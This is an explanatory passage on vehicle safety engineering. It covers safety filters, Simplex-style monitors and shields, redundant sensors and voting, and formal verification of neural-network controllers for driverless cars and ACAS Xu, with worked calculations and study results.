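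A safety filter uses this condition to correct another controller, which may be learned. At each moment it keeps the planned action if the condition allows it, and otherwise picks the closest permitted action. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, measure closeness by the squared difference between the two actions, which a computer can minimise quickly. They tested their filter in simulations of an F-16 fighter, where it limits an automatic assistant so that the pilot's workload stays within bounds.

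Suppose that a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, v²/16. The condition then works out as

braking ≥ 8 × (1 − αh/v)

At 20 metres per second the stopping distance is 25 metres. If the obstacle is 55 metres away, h is 30, and with α at 0.5 the car must brake at at least 2 metres per second squared. If the planner's command is to brake at 3, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the command is to hold speed, the filter brakes at 2.

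The value of α determines when the filter intervenes and how hard it brakes. The table covers the case where the planner never slows the car by itself.

| α (per second) | Distance at which braking begins | Hardest braking before the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 105 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 65 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| 2 | 35 m | 7.8 m/s² |

With a low α, the filter brakes early and gently. It will slow the car for many obstacles that the planner would have handled anyway, and for objects so far away that the sensor readings may be wrong. With a high α, it intervenes less often but brakes almost fully when it does, which leaves little margin if the road turns out to be slippery.

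*Vision Zero* proposes a system that starts braking as soon as the gap becomes unsafe and builds up the force gradually. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared, a build-up of 5 metres per second cubed adds only about 8 metres to the 50 it needs to stop. A car that starts braking early enough can allow for this extra distance. Uber used the same build-up limit in Tempe, where it was disastrous because the system had only 1.2 seconds left.

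Gentle braking also makes a false activation less harmful, so the car should brake at a lower probability of a crash. *Vision Zero* therefore suggests tuning such a system to miss fewer emergencies than AEB does, and using it at high speeds too. It estimates that this would prevent about 99 per cent of rear-end crashes, but the figure is a projection and Mobileye sells driving systems. A system that slowed the car whenever its driver followed too closely might also act so often that many people would turn it off.

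There is better evidence that anticipation prevents crashes. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), from the European Commission's research centre, compares four models of a careful driver. UN rules for motorway driving use such models to separate crashes that an automated car should avoid from those that nobody could avoid. In RSS and the two models then in the rules, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully. In the researchers' own model, the driver also slows down gently in advance, and it classed fewer crashes as unavoidable. This model also classified real traffic situations best, though its designers ran the comparison. They proposed adding it to the UN rules, which would hold cars to a higher standard.

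### When every action is forbidden

A safety filter can pick the nearest permitted action only if at least one action is permitted. Uzun and Yildiz's filter always has a permitted action, because it can switch off the automatic assistant and leave the pilot to fly. A driverless car can't hand over control in this way. It is usually permitted to stop, but a filter that permitted nothing else would make the car useless.

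In what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, a robot in a crowd predicts where each person could go in the next few seconds. If it allows for every possibility, the predicted positions spread until they cover the whole floor, and the robot stands still even though the people around it are walking through easily.

Suppose a car on a narrow street takes 0.5 seconds to respond, brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and must assume that any pedestrian could step out at 2 metres per second. Someone standing 2 metres from the car's path would reach that path in one second. At 8 metres per second (29 km/h), the car covers 8 metres in that second and also needs 8 metres to stop, so it can always either get past the pedestrian or stop in time. At any higher speed, there is a stretch of road where it can do neither if the pedestrian steps out.

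| Pedestrian's distance from the car's path | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 58 km/h |
| 2 m | 29 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 14 km/h |
| 1 m | 0 |

When someone is standing a metre away, no speed is low enough for the car to be sure of stopping in time, because she could step into the road before it began to brake. A car that followed this rule could not move on many city streets. Koopman and colleagues similarly argue that if a car had to assume a child was hidden behind every parked car, the result would be "gridlock 24 hours a day".

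RSS deals with this by ruling out unreasonable behaviour, such as a pedestrian leaping out without warning. Koopman and colleagues would make the definition of reasonable behaviour depend on context. A child is unlikely to run into the street in the middle of the night, but much more likely to do so just after a ball has rolled into it, so the car should switch to a very low speed when it detects the ball. They leave the mathematics of this switching to future work.

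Another approach is to limit the probability of a collision instead of ruling one out. Under this limit, called a chance constraint, the car may take any action whose collision risk stays below a set level. An earlier controller assumed worst-case braking by the car ahead, which significantly reduced road capacity unless most cars were automated and connected. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) used a chance constraint instead, and capacity improved once enough cars were automated and connected.

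Koopman and colleagues reject this for the distance formula because it would give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also warn that using a "worst case" that is only probably the worst hides the problem. The objection is fair, but their own method still relies on probability when the car chooses a region, so a wrong choice can make the proof irrelevant. Their method does let engineers test each region's guarantee separately from the car's ability to recognise which region it is in.

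A car that may swerve as well as brake can keep a shorter gap, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules. The paper also suggests that cars should use signs of intention, such as a flashing indicator. A pedestrian who has seen the car and stopped is less likely to step out than one looking at a phone. But a car that expects people to make way will sometimes misjudge whether they have noticed it, and under RSS, drivers should not insist on their right of way.

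Koopman and colleagues suggest that new services drive at under 20 km/h in most conditions, and faster only in conditions that engineers have studied and tested. At under 20 km/h, cars stop quickly and collisions rarely kill pedestrians. Under the worst-case rule above, a car at 20 km/h could pass anyone standing at least 1.7 metres from its path.

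## Does a simple safety monitor make a learned driver safe?

The proofs behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and safety filters hold only for a car that obeys the rules, and nobody can inspect a large neural network and confirm that it always will. One way around this is to leave the network unproved and let a simpler component overrule it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered this arrangement, called Simplex.

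### How Simplex works

A Simplex system has two controllers and a safety monitor that switches between them. The high-performance controller, which may be a learned driver, drives nearly all the time, although nobody has verified it. The simple controller may only be able to brake to a stop, but engineers can verify it.

The learned driver proposes an action several times a second. The switch calculates where that action would put the car by the next check, and whether the simple controller could still prevent a collision from there. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the simple controller takes over at once, while the car is still in its safe set.

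The proof, like the one for RSS, repeats a single step. The car starts in the safe set, and every action it takes has either passed the check or come from the simple controller. Both kinds of action keep the car in the safe set, so it never leaves. This holds however badly the learned driver behaves. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the proof: the check never passes an unsafe action, the simple controller always has a safe action available, and both operate in conditions for which engineers verified them.

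But the proof puts no limit on how many safe actions the check rejects.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry, and the simple controller can only brake, at a guaranteed 4 metres per second squared. It needs 50 metres to stop. With 5 metres added for sensor error and the time between checks, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller 55 metres from the lorry. A learned driver that was going to change lanes at 40 metres would be overridden before it could do so. If the simple controller could guarantee 8 metres per second squared, the monitor could wait until 30 metres and the lane change would go ahead. The less the simple controller can do, the earlier the monitor must intervene and the less the learned driver can use its skill.

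### What a cautious switch costs

Bansal and colleagues measured this drawback in simulation. They started from their earlier system, Perception Simplex, whose monitor detects obstacles with lidar and a geometric method that uses no machine learning. The method provably detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. A low obstacle is certain to be detected only at close range, so the guarantee holds only up to a maximum speed. If the learned driver misses an obstacle, the monitor stops the car.

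This monitor has no information about lanes, so it also stops the car for obstacles beside its path. Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the learned driver's estimate of where the lanes are. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues made the learned driver miss a stationary obstacle and ran each version ten times.

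| | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: runs that finished the route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the older monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the monitor that uses lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the first test, neither monitored car finished the route, because a run ended once the car had stopped. In a separate simulator, the monitor sent the location of the missed obstacle to the planner, which found a way past it in 29 of 39 runs. This is better than using the monitor to stop the car, but it works only if the planner can respond in time.

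The guarantee holds only if obstacles are stationary or moving away, no sensor fails, and the lane estimate is right. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by comparing lane detection to the brakes, because a car that can't find its lane is dangerous with or without a monitor. They accept that risk rises when the learned driver gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. They call the increase marginal, but it can be large. Suppose that a lane error alone causes a crash 10 per cent of the time, a missed obstacle alone does so 90 per cent of the time, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. When both errors occur, their formulas give a crash probability of 10 per cent with the older monitor, about 50 per cent with the new one and 91 per cent with none. The lane and obstacle estimates also came from the same network and sensors, so low sun could spoil both at once.

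A monitor that can do more than brake can be less disruptive than one that can't. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes one built at Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, for a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving. A rule-based layer checks each planned path against the car's physical limits, the traffic rules and the predicted positions of other road users. If the path fails, the layer generates alternatives that hold speed, keep a distance or stop, and picks the acceptable one closest to the original.

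| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with rule-based layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (including passes within 5 cm) | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Over-passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Over-passive driving here means travelling at least 5 metres per second slower than the human in the recording, and falling behind. Vitelli and colleagues call the increase a necessary trade-off. Uncomfortable braking fell steeply, probably because the layer also replaced jerky paths with smoother ones, so a monitor need not make braking harsher. The planner was still immature, with a collision every 217 miles even after the layer was added. Over more than 150 miles on San Francisco streets, with safety drivers aboard, the layer was in control 7.9 per cent of the time, which is too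 often to consider it just an emergency system.

Another way to reduce the performance loss is to give up the worst-case guarantee. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) studied shields, which are monitors that replace any action they classify as unsafe. Its worst-case shields perform much worse when information arrives late, because they must allow for everything that could have happened during the delay. In a simple grid game, a robot collected treasure while a shield kept it away from a child who was chasing it. The robot's average score fell from 50 to 30 as the delay rose from zero to three steps.

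He then tried a probability-based shield in a simulated car park. For each possible action, it calculates the chance of avoiding a pedestrian over the next few steps, and it allows the action if this chance is at least a set fraction of the best action's chance. If the fraction is 95 per cent and the best action is 99 per cent safe, the shield allows any action that is at least about 94 per cent safe. The best action always passes, so a shield for one pedestrian never forbids every action. But the car runs a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian, and in principle two shields could have no allowed action in common.

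Cano Córdoba compared this shield with automatic emergency braking (AEB) in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds.

| Average over the runs | AEB only | Shield only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time AEB was active | 19% | | 8% |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 4.07 | 3.95 |
| Distance to destination (m) | 13.2 | 12.8 | 14.2 |

The shield gave the smoothest ride while keeping about the same distance from pedestrians. Using both systems halved the time AEB was active, but the car made less progress and braked more than with either system alone. The results varied so much between runs that most of these differences could be due to chance. The thesis doesn't report collisions, so we can't tell whether the smoother ride made the car less safe. The simulated pedestrians also change direction at random and have no momentum, unlike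 real ones.

### A monitor that puts the pilot first

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System was designed with this drawback in mind. The US Air Force has used it since 2014 to prevent crashes by pilots who have lost consciousness or their sense of direction. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it automatically rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system flies this recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

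Its designers ranked doing no harm as the first requirement, not impeding the pilot as the second, and avoiding the collision as the third. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept pulling them away from it. So the system waits until a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so. Intervening that late is rarely a nuisance, because the pilot's inaction is evidence of an emergency. The system has saved more than ten pilots, including a student who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016.

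Putting collision avoidance last was reasonable because a trained pilot avoids the ground nearly every time without help, and because the ground doesn't move and is on a map. A driverless car has neither advantage. When a learned driver doesn't brake for a pedestrian, it may have failed to detect her or may have correctly predicted that she will stop. If the monitor waits to find out which, it uses up the distance in which it could have acted.

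### What the monitor can detect

A monitor can only act on what its own sensors and software detect. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, classify monitors by where they get their picture of the road. The simplest kind, which includes the layer in SafetyNet, checks the planned path against the learned driver's own picture. It catches bad plans, but it misses any pedestrian the learned driver has missed. This is a serious gap. Hanselaar and colleagues cite a study of test drives in which 69 per cent of human takeovers came from limitations of the system in the circumstances it met, and only 14 per cent from faults such as broken parts.

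Giving the monitor its own perception system solves part of the problem but creates another. If the monitor detects an object that isn't there, the car brakes hard for no reason, and on a motorway it may stop in the fast lane. Some designs also intervene whenever the two perception systems disagree. Hanselaar and colleagues warn that separate systems constantly differ in ways that don't matter, so such a car keeps stopping. A disagreement also doesn't show which system is wrong. Alternatively, the planner can use only the space that both systems classify as free, so that it steers round a phantom object early instead of braking for it late. This couples the two systems more closely, which makes it harder to develop them separately.

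A monitor's effectiveness also depends on the area it watches. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that has its own lidar, can brake the car and runs on a small embedded computer. They simulated a car driving at up to 30 km/h along straight and curved paths, with a post at the outer edge of the space its body would sweep through. When the monitor watched a simple slanted box ahead of the car, it always detected the post, but in 36 per cent of runs it did so too late to stop. When it watched a strip traced by the car's rear corners, it missed the post in 58 per cent of runs, mostly on tight bends. When it watched a region that followed the whole body through the curve, it detected the post every time, and the car never hit it.

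Pan and colleagues then tested the braking rule on 200,000 simulated encounters with a braking vehicle ahead and 200,000 with someone crossing.

| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Someone crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Share with no braking command | 0.05% | 24.2% |
| False braking in harmless encounters | 4 of 18 | 799 of 71,497 (1.12%) |

The crossing result is poor because the rule usually requires several consecutive lidar scans to agree, and a pedestrian 40 centimetres wide blocks little of the path until she is close. Even the 24.2 per cent may overstate the monitor's effectiveness, since it measures braking commands, not collisions prevented. On average the command came 0.35 seconds before impact, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to begin responding.

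The false rate was 1.12 per cent in a test where about 64 per cent of the crossings were heading for a collision. If only one in 10,000 crossings on real streets were heading for a collision, the monitor would brake falsely about 148 times for each correct intervention. Pan and colleagues accept the misses to keep false braking rare. They reason that the main driving system will handle any pedestrian who is visible for long enough, leaving the monitor to deal with sudden intrusions. This assumes that the main system will fail in the situations the monitor handles well.

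### When a safer driver makes a less safe car

A monitor's coverage is the share of the controller's would-be accidents that the monitor prevents. Coverage seems to make safety easier to prove. Suppose a learned driver gets into a hazardous situation once in 10,000 hours and the monitor prevents 99.9 per cent of the resulting accidents. The car should then crash once in 10 million hours, a rate that would take far too long to test directly. Improving the driver should make the car safer still.

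Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, show that this reasoning can fail because a monitor's coverage also depends on the driver. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive in CARLA, a widely used simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. They paired each version with the same monitor, which used lidar and conventional software to estimate the distance and speed of objects ahead and braked when the car got too close.

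Terrosi and colleagues created 2,400 scenarios by taking 150 starting points, giving each a route through 15 other places, and running every route in four traffic conditions with four random variations of each. Normal traffic meant 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other conditions doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The simulator then replayed the same drive with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the crash being tested. The limit also meant that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one.

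The table compares the second and fifth versions, which were the two safest drivers on their own.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

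In every condition, the later driver was safer than the earlier one without the monitor but more dangerous with it. With twice as many vehicles, it crashed 26 per cent less often without the monitor and 18 per cent more often with it. The monitor still made both drivers much safer, but it helped the later one less.

Over 100 kilometres with twice the vehicles, the earlier driver would have crashed 69 times without the monitor, which prevented about 52 of those crashes and missed 17. The later driver would have crashed 51 times, and the monitor prevented about 31 of those crashes and missed 20. Further training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, which by itself would lower the monitor's coverage without making the car less safe. The car became less safe because the later driver also got into slightly more situations that the monitor couldn't rescue.

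Terrosi and colleagues don't say what those situations were, but we can imagine some. If a driver brakes late for queues, a braking monitor can easily prevent many crashes. If training corrects that habit but makes the driver more willing to turn across traffic, the remaining hazards come from the side, where braking may not help.

The drivers tested were very bad. Even the best crashed about once every two kilometres in the heavier traffic, and all five came from a single course of training. The paper gives no margins of error, and the 4 per cent rise in normal traffic could easily be chance. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. SafetyNet, by Vitelli and colleagues, provides contrary evidence. Its rule-based layer kept collisions close to zero whether the planner had trained on 5 hours of driving or 300. That layer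 could do more than brake, which may have left fewer situations in which it couldn't prevent a crash.

Still, one example is enough to show that developers can't assume a monitor's coverage will hold after the driver changes. A developer who measured coverage with the driver's second version and relied on that figure for the fifth would have underestimated the car's crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over the four conditions. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the driver and monitor together after every change to the driver. That is a heavy burden for companies that retrain their networks often, and it removes much of the appeal of a monitor that engineers verify only once.

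The test should also count the crashes that get past the monitor, since coverage alone can make the system look safer or less safe than it is. A fall in coverage is harmless if the driver has just stopped making the easy mistakes. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training a driver on its monitor's alerts would make things worse. A driver penalized whenever the monitor steps in will learn to avoid the hazards the monitor detects, but it learns nothing from those the monitor misses.

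### Two sensors or three

Redundant sensing faces the same difficulty, because its benefit depends on how the sensors' failures are related. Suppose several sensors each miss one emergency in 1,000 and raise a false alarm in one harmless situation in 1,000, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Missed emergencies | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
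| Either of two sensors detects danger | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Both of two sensors detect danger | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least two of three detect danger | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Braking when either of two sensors detects danger nearly eliminates misses but doubles false activations, and each extra sensor adds more. Requiring both to agree does the reverse. Two-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error, because the vote is wrong only if at least two sensors make the same mistake at once. If each sensor is wrong independently with probability p, a given pair is wrong together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the vote is wrong with probability at most 3p².

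Weast relies on the either-sensor rule. He proposes one set of cameras and a separate set of radar and lidar, each able to support safe driving alone. He calculates that if each set fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, both will fail together once in 100 million hours. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is 2,000 times safer by his own figure of one human injury crash in 50,000 hours. The design is attractive because a fleet of 100 cars could test each set in a few months.

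The extra false activations may be tolerable on motorways. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye used recordings of German motorway traffic to estimate which perception errors lead to collisions. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm causes a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres, or about half a second, away. They therefore left false alarms out of their calculation, and found that to keep collisions to one in a million hours, a car must miss an object less than once in 100,000 hours. Their reasoning applies to brief false alarms and cars following in lane. It may not hold for a truck that stops completely, as some Freightliner owners reported. Oboril and colleagues also assume that perception errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than in safe ones, which would be untrue in heavy spray or fog.

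These gains shrink if the sensors tend to fail together. Mobileye's engineers account for this with a factor c, such that two sensors fail together with probability at most cp². Voting then errs with probability at most 3cp². If failures are fully independent, c is 1. If p is 1 in 10,000 and 1 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that also makes another sensor fail, c is about 100, and the bound rises from 3 in 100 million to 3 in a million.

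Mobileye argues that c is small because cameras, radar and lidar rely on different physics. Mud on a camera lens doesn't affect radar, and a steel plate that causes errors in radar doesn't cause them in a camera. Critics answer that the systems still share the weather, the maps, the engineers and often the training data. An object missing from the training set could defeat every learned component at once. A 1986 software experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson supports the critics. They tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

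Measuring c is also difficult because it requires observing rare failures that coincide. If p is 1 in 10,000 per hour, a million hours of driving without a joint failure would show only that c is probably below 300. Testing can rule out strongly linked failures, but the claim that c is close to 1 has to be based on engineering arguments.

Another limitation of voting is that it works only for questions with a few possible answers, such as whether there is a car ahead. Three planners may propose three different acceptable paths, leaving no majority. Mobileye's design for choosing a path has a primary system that proposes one, a guardian that checks whether it is acceptable, and a fallback that supplies another if the guardian rejects the first. The car takes a bad path only if at least two of the three fail. Either the primary's path is bad and the guardian approves it, or the guardian rejects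 the primary's path, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback's path is bad. The bound is again 3cp².

The arrangement resembles Simplex, but the fallback can be a capable driver, whereas a basic Simplex system might only brake. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good path, the car follows another good path and passengers may not notice. Because a false intervention does little harm, the designers can make the guardian strict. However, they must build and test a second system that can drive.

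### What developers do now

Several leading developers have moved to end-to-end models, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path, but have kept a separate layer to check the model. Nvidia runs such a model beside an older rule-based driving system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that an evaluator chooses between the two, using the older system when the model's confidence is low. In December 2025, Waymo described its driver as a large learned model whose planned paths go through a separate validation layer in the car. Mobileye uses its primary-guardian-fallback design.

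Tesla, the best-known company to take the opposite approach, replaced most of the hand-written driving code in its driver-assistance software with a single network in 2024. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, argued in October 2025 that written rules handle everyday trade-offs badly. His example was a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on how deep the puddle looks and how far ahead the oncoming lane is clear, and a network can learn such judgements from human drivers.

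This is a good argument against writing the whole driver as rules, but a monitor only has to block the oncoming lane when a car is coming, not choose between that lane and the puddle. The better objection is that a monitor's perception is usually cruder than the network's, so as the network improves, a growing share of their disagreements will be the monitor's mistakes.

How much that matters depends mainly on how often the monitor brakes falsely. Suppose it prevents 75 per cent of the crashes the driver would cause, each of those crashes would injure someone, and one false activation in 10,000 injures someone (the rough guess used earlier for AEB). If the monitor brakes falsely once in 1,000 hours, its false braking injures someone once in 10 million hours. It then prevents more injuries than it causes unless the driver alone crashes less than once in 7.5 million hours, which is 150 times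 better than Weast's figure for humans. If it brakes falsely once an hour, it causes more injuries than it prevents when the driver alone crashes less than once in 7,500 hours, and an average human already crashes much less often than that.

The calculation leaves out delays and annoyance, and it assumes that coverage stays at 75 per cent as the driver improves. If an update cut coverage to 10 per cent, the monitor with the lower false rate would stop being worthwhile once the driver crashed less than once per million hours.

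## What can be proved about a system that contains a neural network?

The Simplex proof does not cover the neural network, and the switch may override the network when nothing is wrong. If engineers could prove that the network itself behaves safely, the switch could override it less often or not at all.

Every formal guarantee has three parts: a model of the world, a specification, and a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a deliberately crude example. In the model, a car is p metres from a point it must not reach, such as a wall. Its controller picks a new velocity v at least once every T seconds, and the change takes effect at once. The velocity is negative when the car moves towards the wall. The specification is that p stays above zero.

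The controller may choose any velocity for which p + Tv is above zero. At 10 metres from the wall, with T at half a second, it may approach at any speed below 20 metres per second. If p is above zero now, it will still be above zero at the next decision, when the same argument applies again. This proves the guarantee for a trip of any length.

A computer can check that proof, but people have to judge the model and the specification. Here the model lets the car change speed instantly, which real cars can't do, and the specification doesn't require the car to move.

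### Proofs about the physics

Prebet and colleagues then studied a more realistic problem, in which a car follows another in one highway lane and a neural network decides whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate. They wrote their model in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. A typical statement in this logic is that a condition holds after every possible run of a program. The program can include choices that the car doesn't control, so the proof covers anything the driver ahead might do within stated limits.

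In the model, the front car may change its acceleration at any moment. The car behind it chooses an action at least every T seconds, and its brakes always deliver at least a guaranteed force. Before each action, the controller checks whether the rear car could wait until the next decision to brake and still stop behind the front car, even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. If not, the rear car brakes immediately.

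This is close to the minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), but here the required gap depends on what the follower is about to do. The table uses the figures from the earlier RSS example, in which both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with half a second between decisions.

| Follower's next action | Gap required |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| Hold speed | 35 m |
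| Brake at 4 m/s² or more | 25 m |

RSS gives 40.4 metres in every case, because it allows for the car speeding up before it responds. With a gap of 37 metres, a monitor based on the new check would let the network keep the car at its current speed, so the monitor would intervene less often while giving the same guarantee. KeYmaera X, a program for building and checking such proofs, confirmed in under a minute that no collision can happen in the model.

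The proof applies to any controller that takes only actions the check permits, and there are three ways to ensure that a network does this. A monitor can replace a forbidden action with braking. A shield can pick the permitted action that the network ranks highest. Or engineers can search in advance for situations in the safe set where the network would choose a forbidden action. If there are none, the network needs no monitor.

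Prebet and colleagues tried the search on a network they had trained in highway-env, the simulator supplied with the problem. When the search failed, they trained a much smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, in traffic where cars often braked suddenly.

| | First network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the search | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Groups of situations with a forbidden action | about 14,900 | 11,059 |
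| Resulting crashes in simulation, front car driving normally | 538 | 4,852 |
| Resulting crashes in simulation, front car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 ordinary test runs, front car braking hard | 996 | 0 |

The last row shows why the search is useful. The smaller network never crashed in ordinary tests, so a developer who relied on them might have approved it. The search found thousands of situations in which it did crash, and braking would have prevented nearly all of those crashes. Those situations may be rare on the road. The crash counts also don't show which network is more dangerous, because the groups vary in size and the second search covered up to five cars instead of two.

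The first network did badly because front cars in the simulator seldom brake hard, so it had little chance to learn about hard braking. With either a monitor or a shield, it had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car. Its average performance score rose from 5.4 to 16.5, close to the 17.6 it had earned in normal traffic without protection, so the safety gain did not come from keeping the car still.

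### When the simulator doesn't match the model

The networks supplied with the problem did not match its written specification, in which the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, "brake" lowered the car's target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then moved the car towards the target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by aiming for 15, and so speed up. A proof that braking prevents collisions would not apply to that car. Prebet and colleagues found the mismatch by examining the networks by hand, and trained their own with a setting that controls the brakes directly.

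The simulator differed from the model in other ways. It moves cars in small time steps, and in 221 cases it recorded a crash even when the car braked at once, which the proof rules out. Finer steps eliminated these crashes. A shield is also meant to check that the world behaves as the model assumes, because its guarantee does not hold otherwise. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most situations, so the researchers relaxed the check.

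The researchers treated the written specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but accept that in other projects the specification could be at fault. Real roads differ from both. The proof also assumes that the controller receives the exact positions and speeds of the two cars, which a real car has to estimate with sensors.

### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers have studied direct verification most closely on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. It either directs the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or gives no instruction. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the system's lookup table takes over 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, while 45 small neural networks trained to imitate the table take less than 3 megabytes. Developers tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but tests can't rule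 out faulty behaviour between the points they cover.

Each network has 300 units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if not. Once you fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and software can quickly check whether a linear function ever breaks a rule. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

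Reluplex, the method the paper introduced, avoids checking most of these patterns by working out each unit's range of possible values. Suppose a unit computes v − 0.5d, where the speed v is between 15 and 20 and the distance d is between 0 and 20. Its lowest possible value is 15 − 10 = 5, so it is always on and the software can skip the other case. Determining whether about a tenth of the units were on or off, either in this way or by trying both cases, was often enough to determine all the rest.

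The researchers tried to prove three kinds of properties: that the networks give no unnecessary turning instructions, that they give consistent instructions in neighbouring situations, and that they don't call for strong turns when the aircraft have plenty of time. The first is a guarantee against false activations, so proofs can cover more than collisions. The proofs hold only within stated ranges of inputs. Reluplex rounds its numbers for speed, so even a completed proof isn't fully certain.

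Exact checking is slow, but faster approximate methods can raise false alarms by failing to confirm properties that hold. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) lists results for one property on 17 of the networks. The exact method confirmed the property for all 17, taking between 9 seconds and 34 minutes for each. An approximate method took at most 35 seconds but failed to confirm the property for seven of them.

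A network can have all its intended properties and still be a poor copy of the table. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes the ten standard properties as limits on how the network ranks its instructions within a bounded set of inputs. These limits leave much of the network's behavior unconstrained. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the networks with the original tables.

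| Situations in the table | Share in which the networks matched it |
|---|---|
| No turn needed | 92 to 99% |
| Turn needed | 57 to 70% |

The networks therefore gave a needless instruction in up to 8 per cent of the harmless situations. This is a share of table entries, not of flying time, so it isn't an alert rate. Where the table requires a turn, a mismatch could mean that the network missed an emergency, or only that it gave a weak turn instead of a strong one. Still, an overall accuracy figure would hide these mismatches, because harmless situations make up most of the table.

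Boniol and colleagues suggest doing without the network. They compress the table into a series of yes-or-no questions, merging identical branches, and the result gives exactly the same instruction as the table in each of its nearly 90 million situations. This works because the table has only six inputs, each with at most 41 values, whereas a camera image has millions of inputs.

The size of network that verifiers can handle depends on the question. They can sometimes show that tiny changes to one photograph won't alter the label that a network with millions of parameters gives it. Questions that cover every situation a controller might meet are much harder. Prebet and colleagues shrank their network to 32 units because the computation needed to find every failure grows exponentially with size. Verification tools are improving, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition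 (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. But a network that drives from camera images can have billions of parameters, and proving how it behaves in every scene is far beyond what current tools can do.

### "Is there a pedestrian?"

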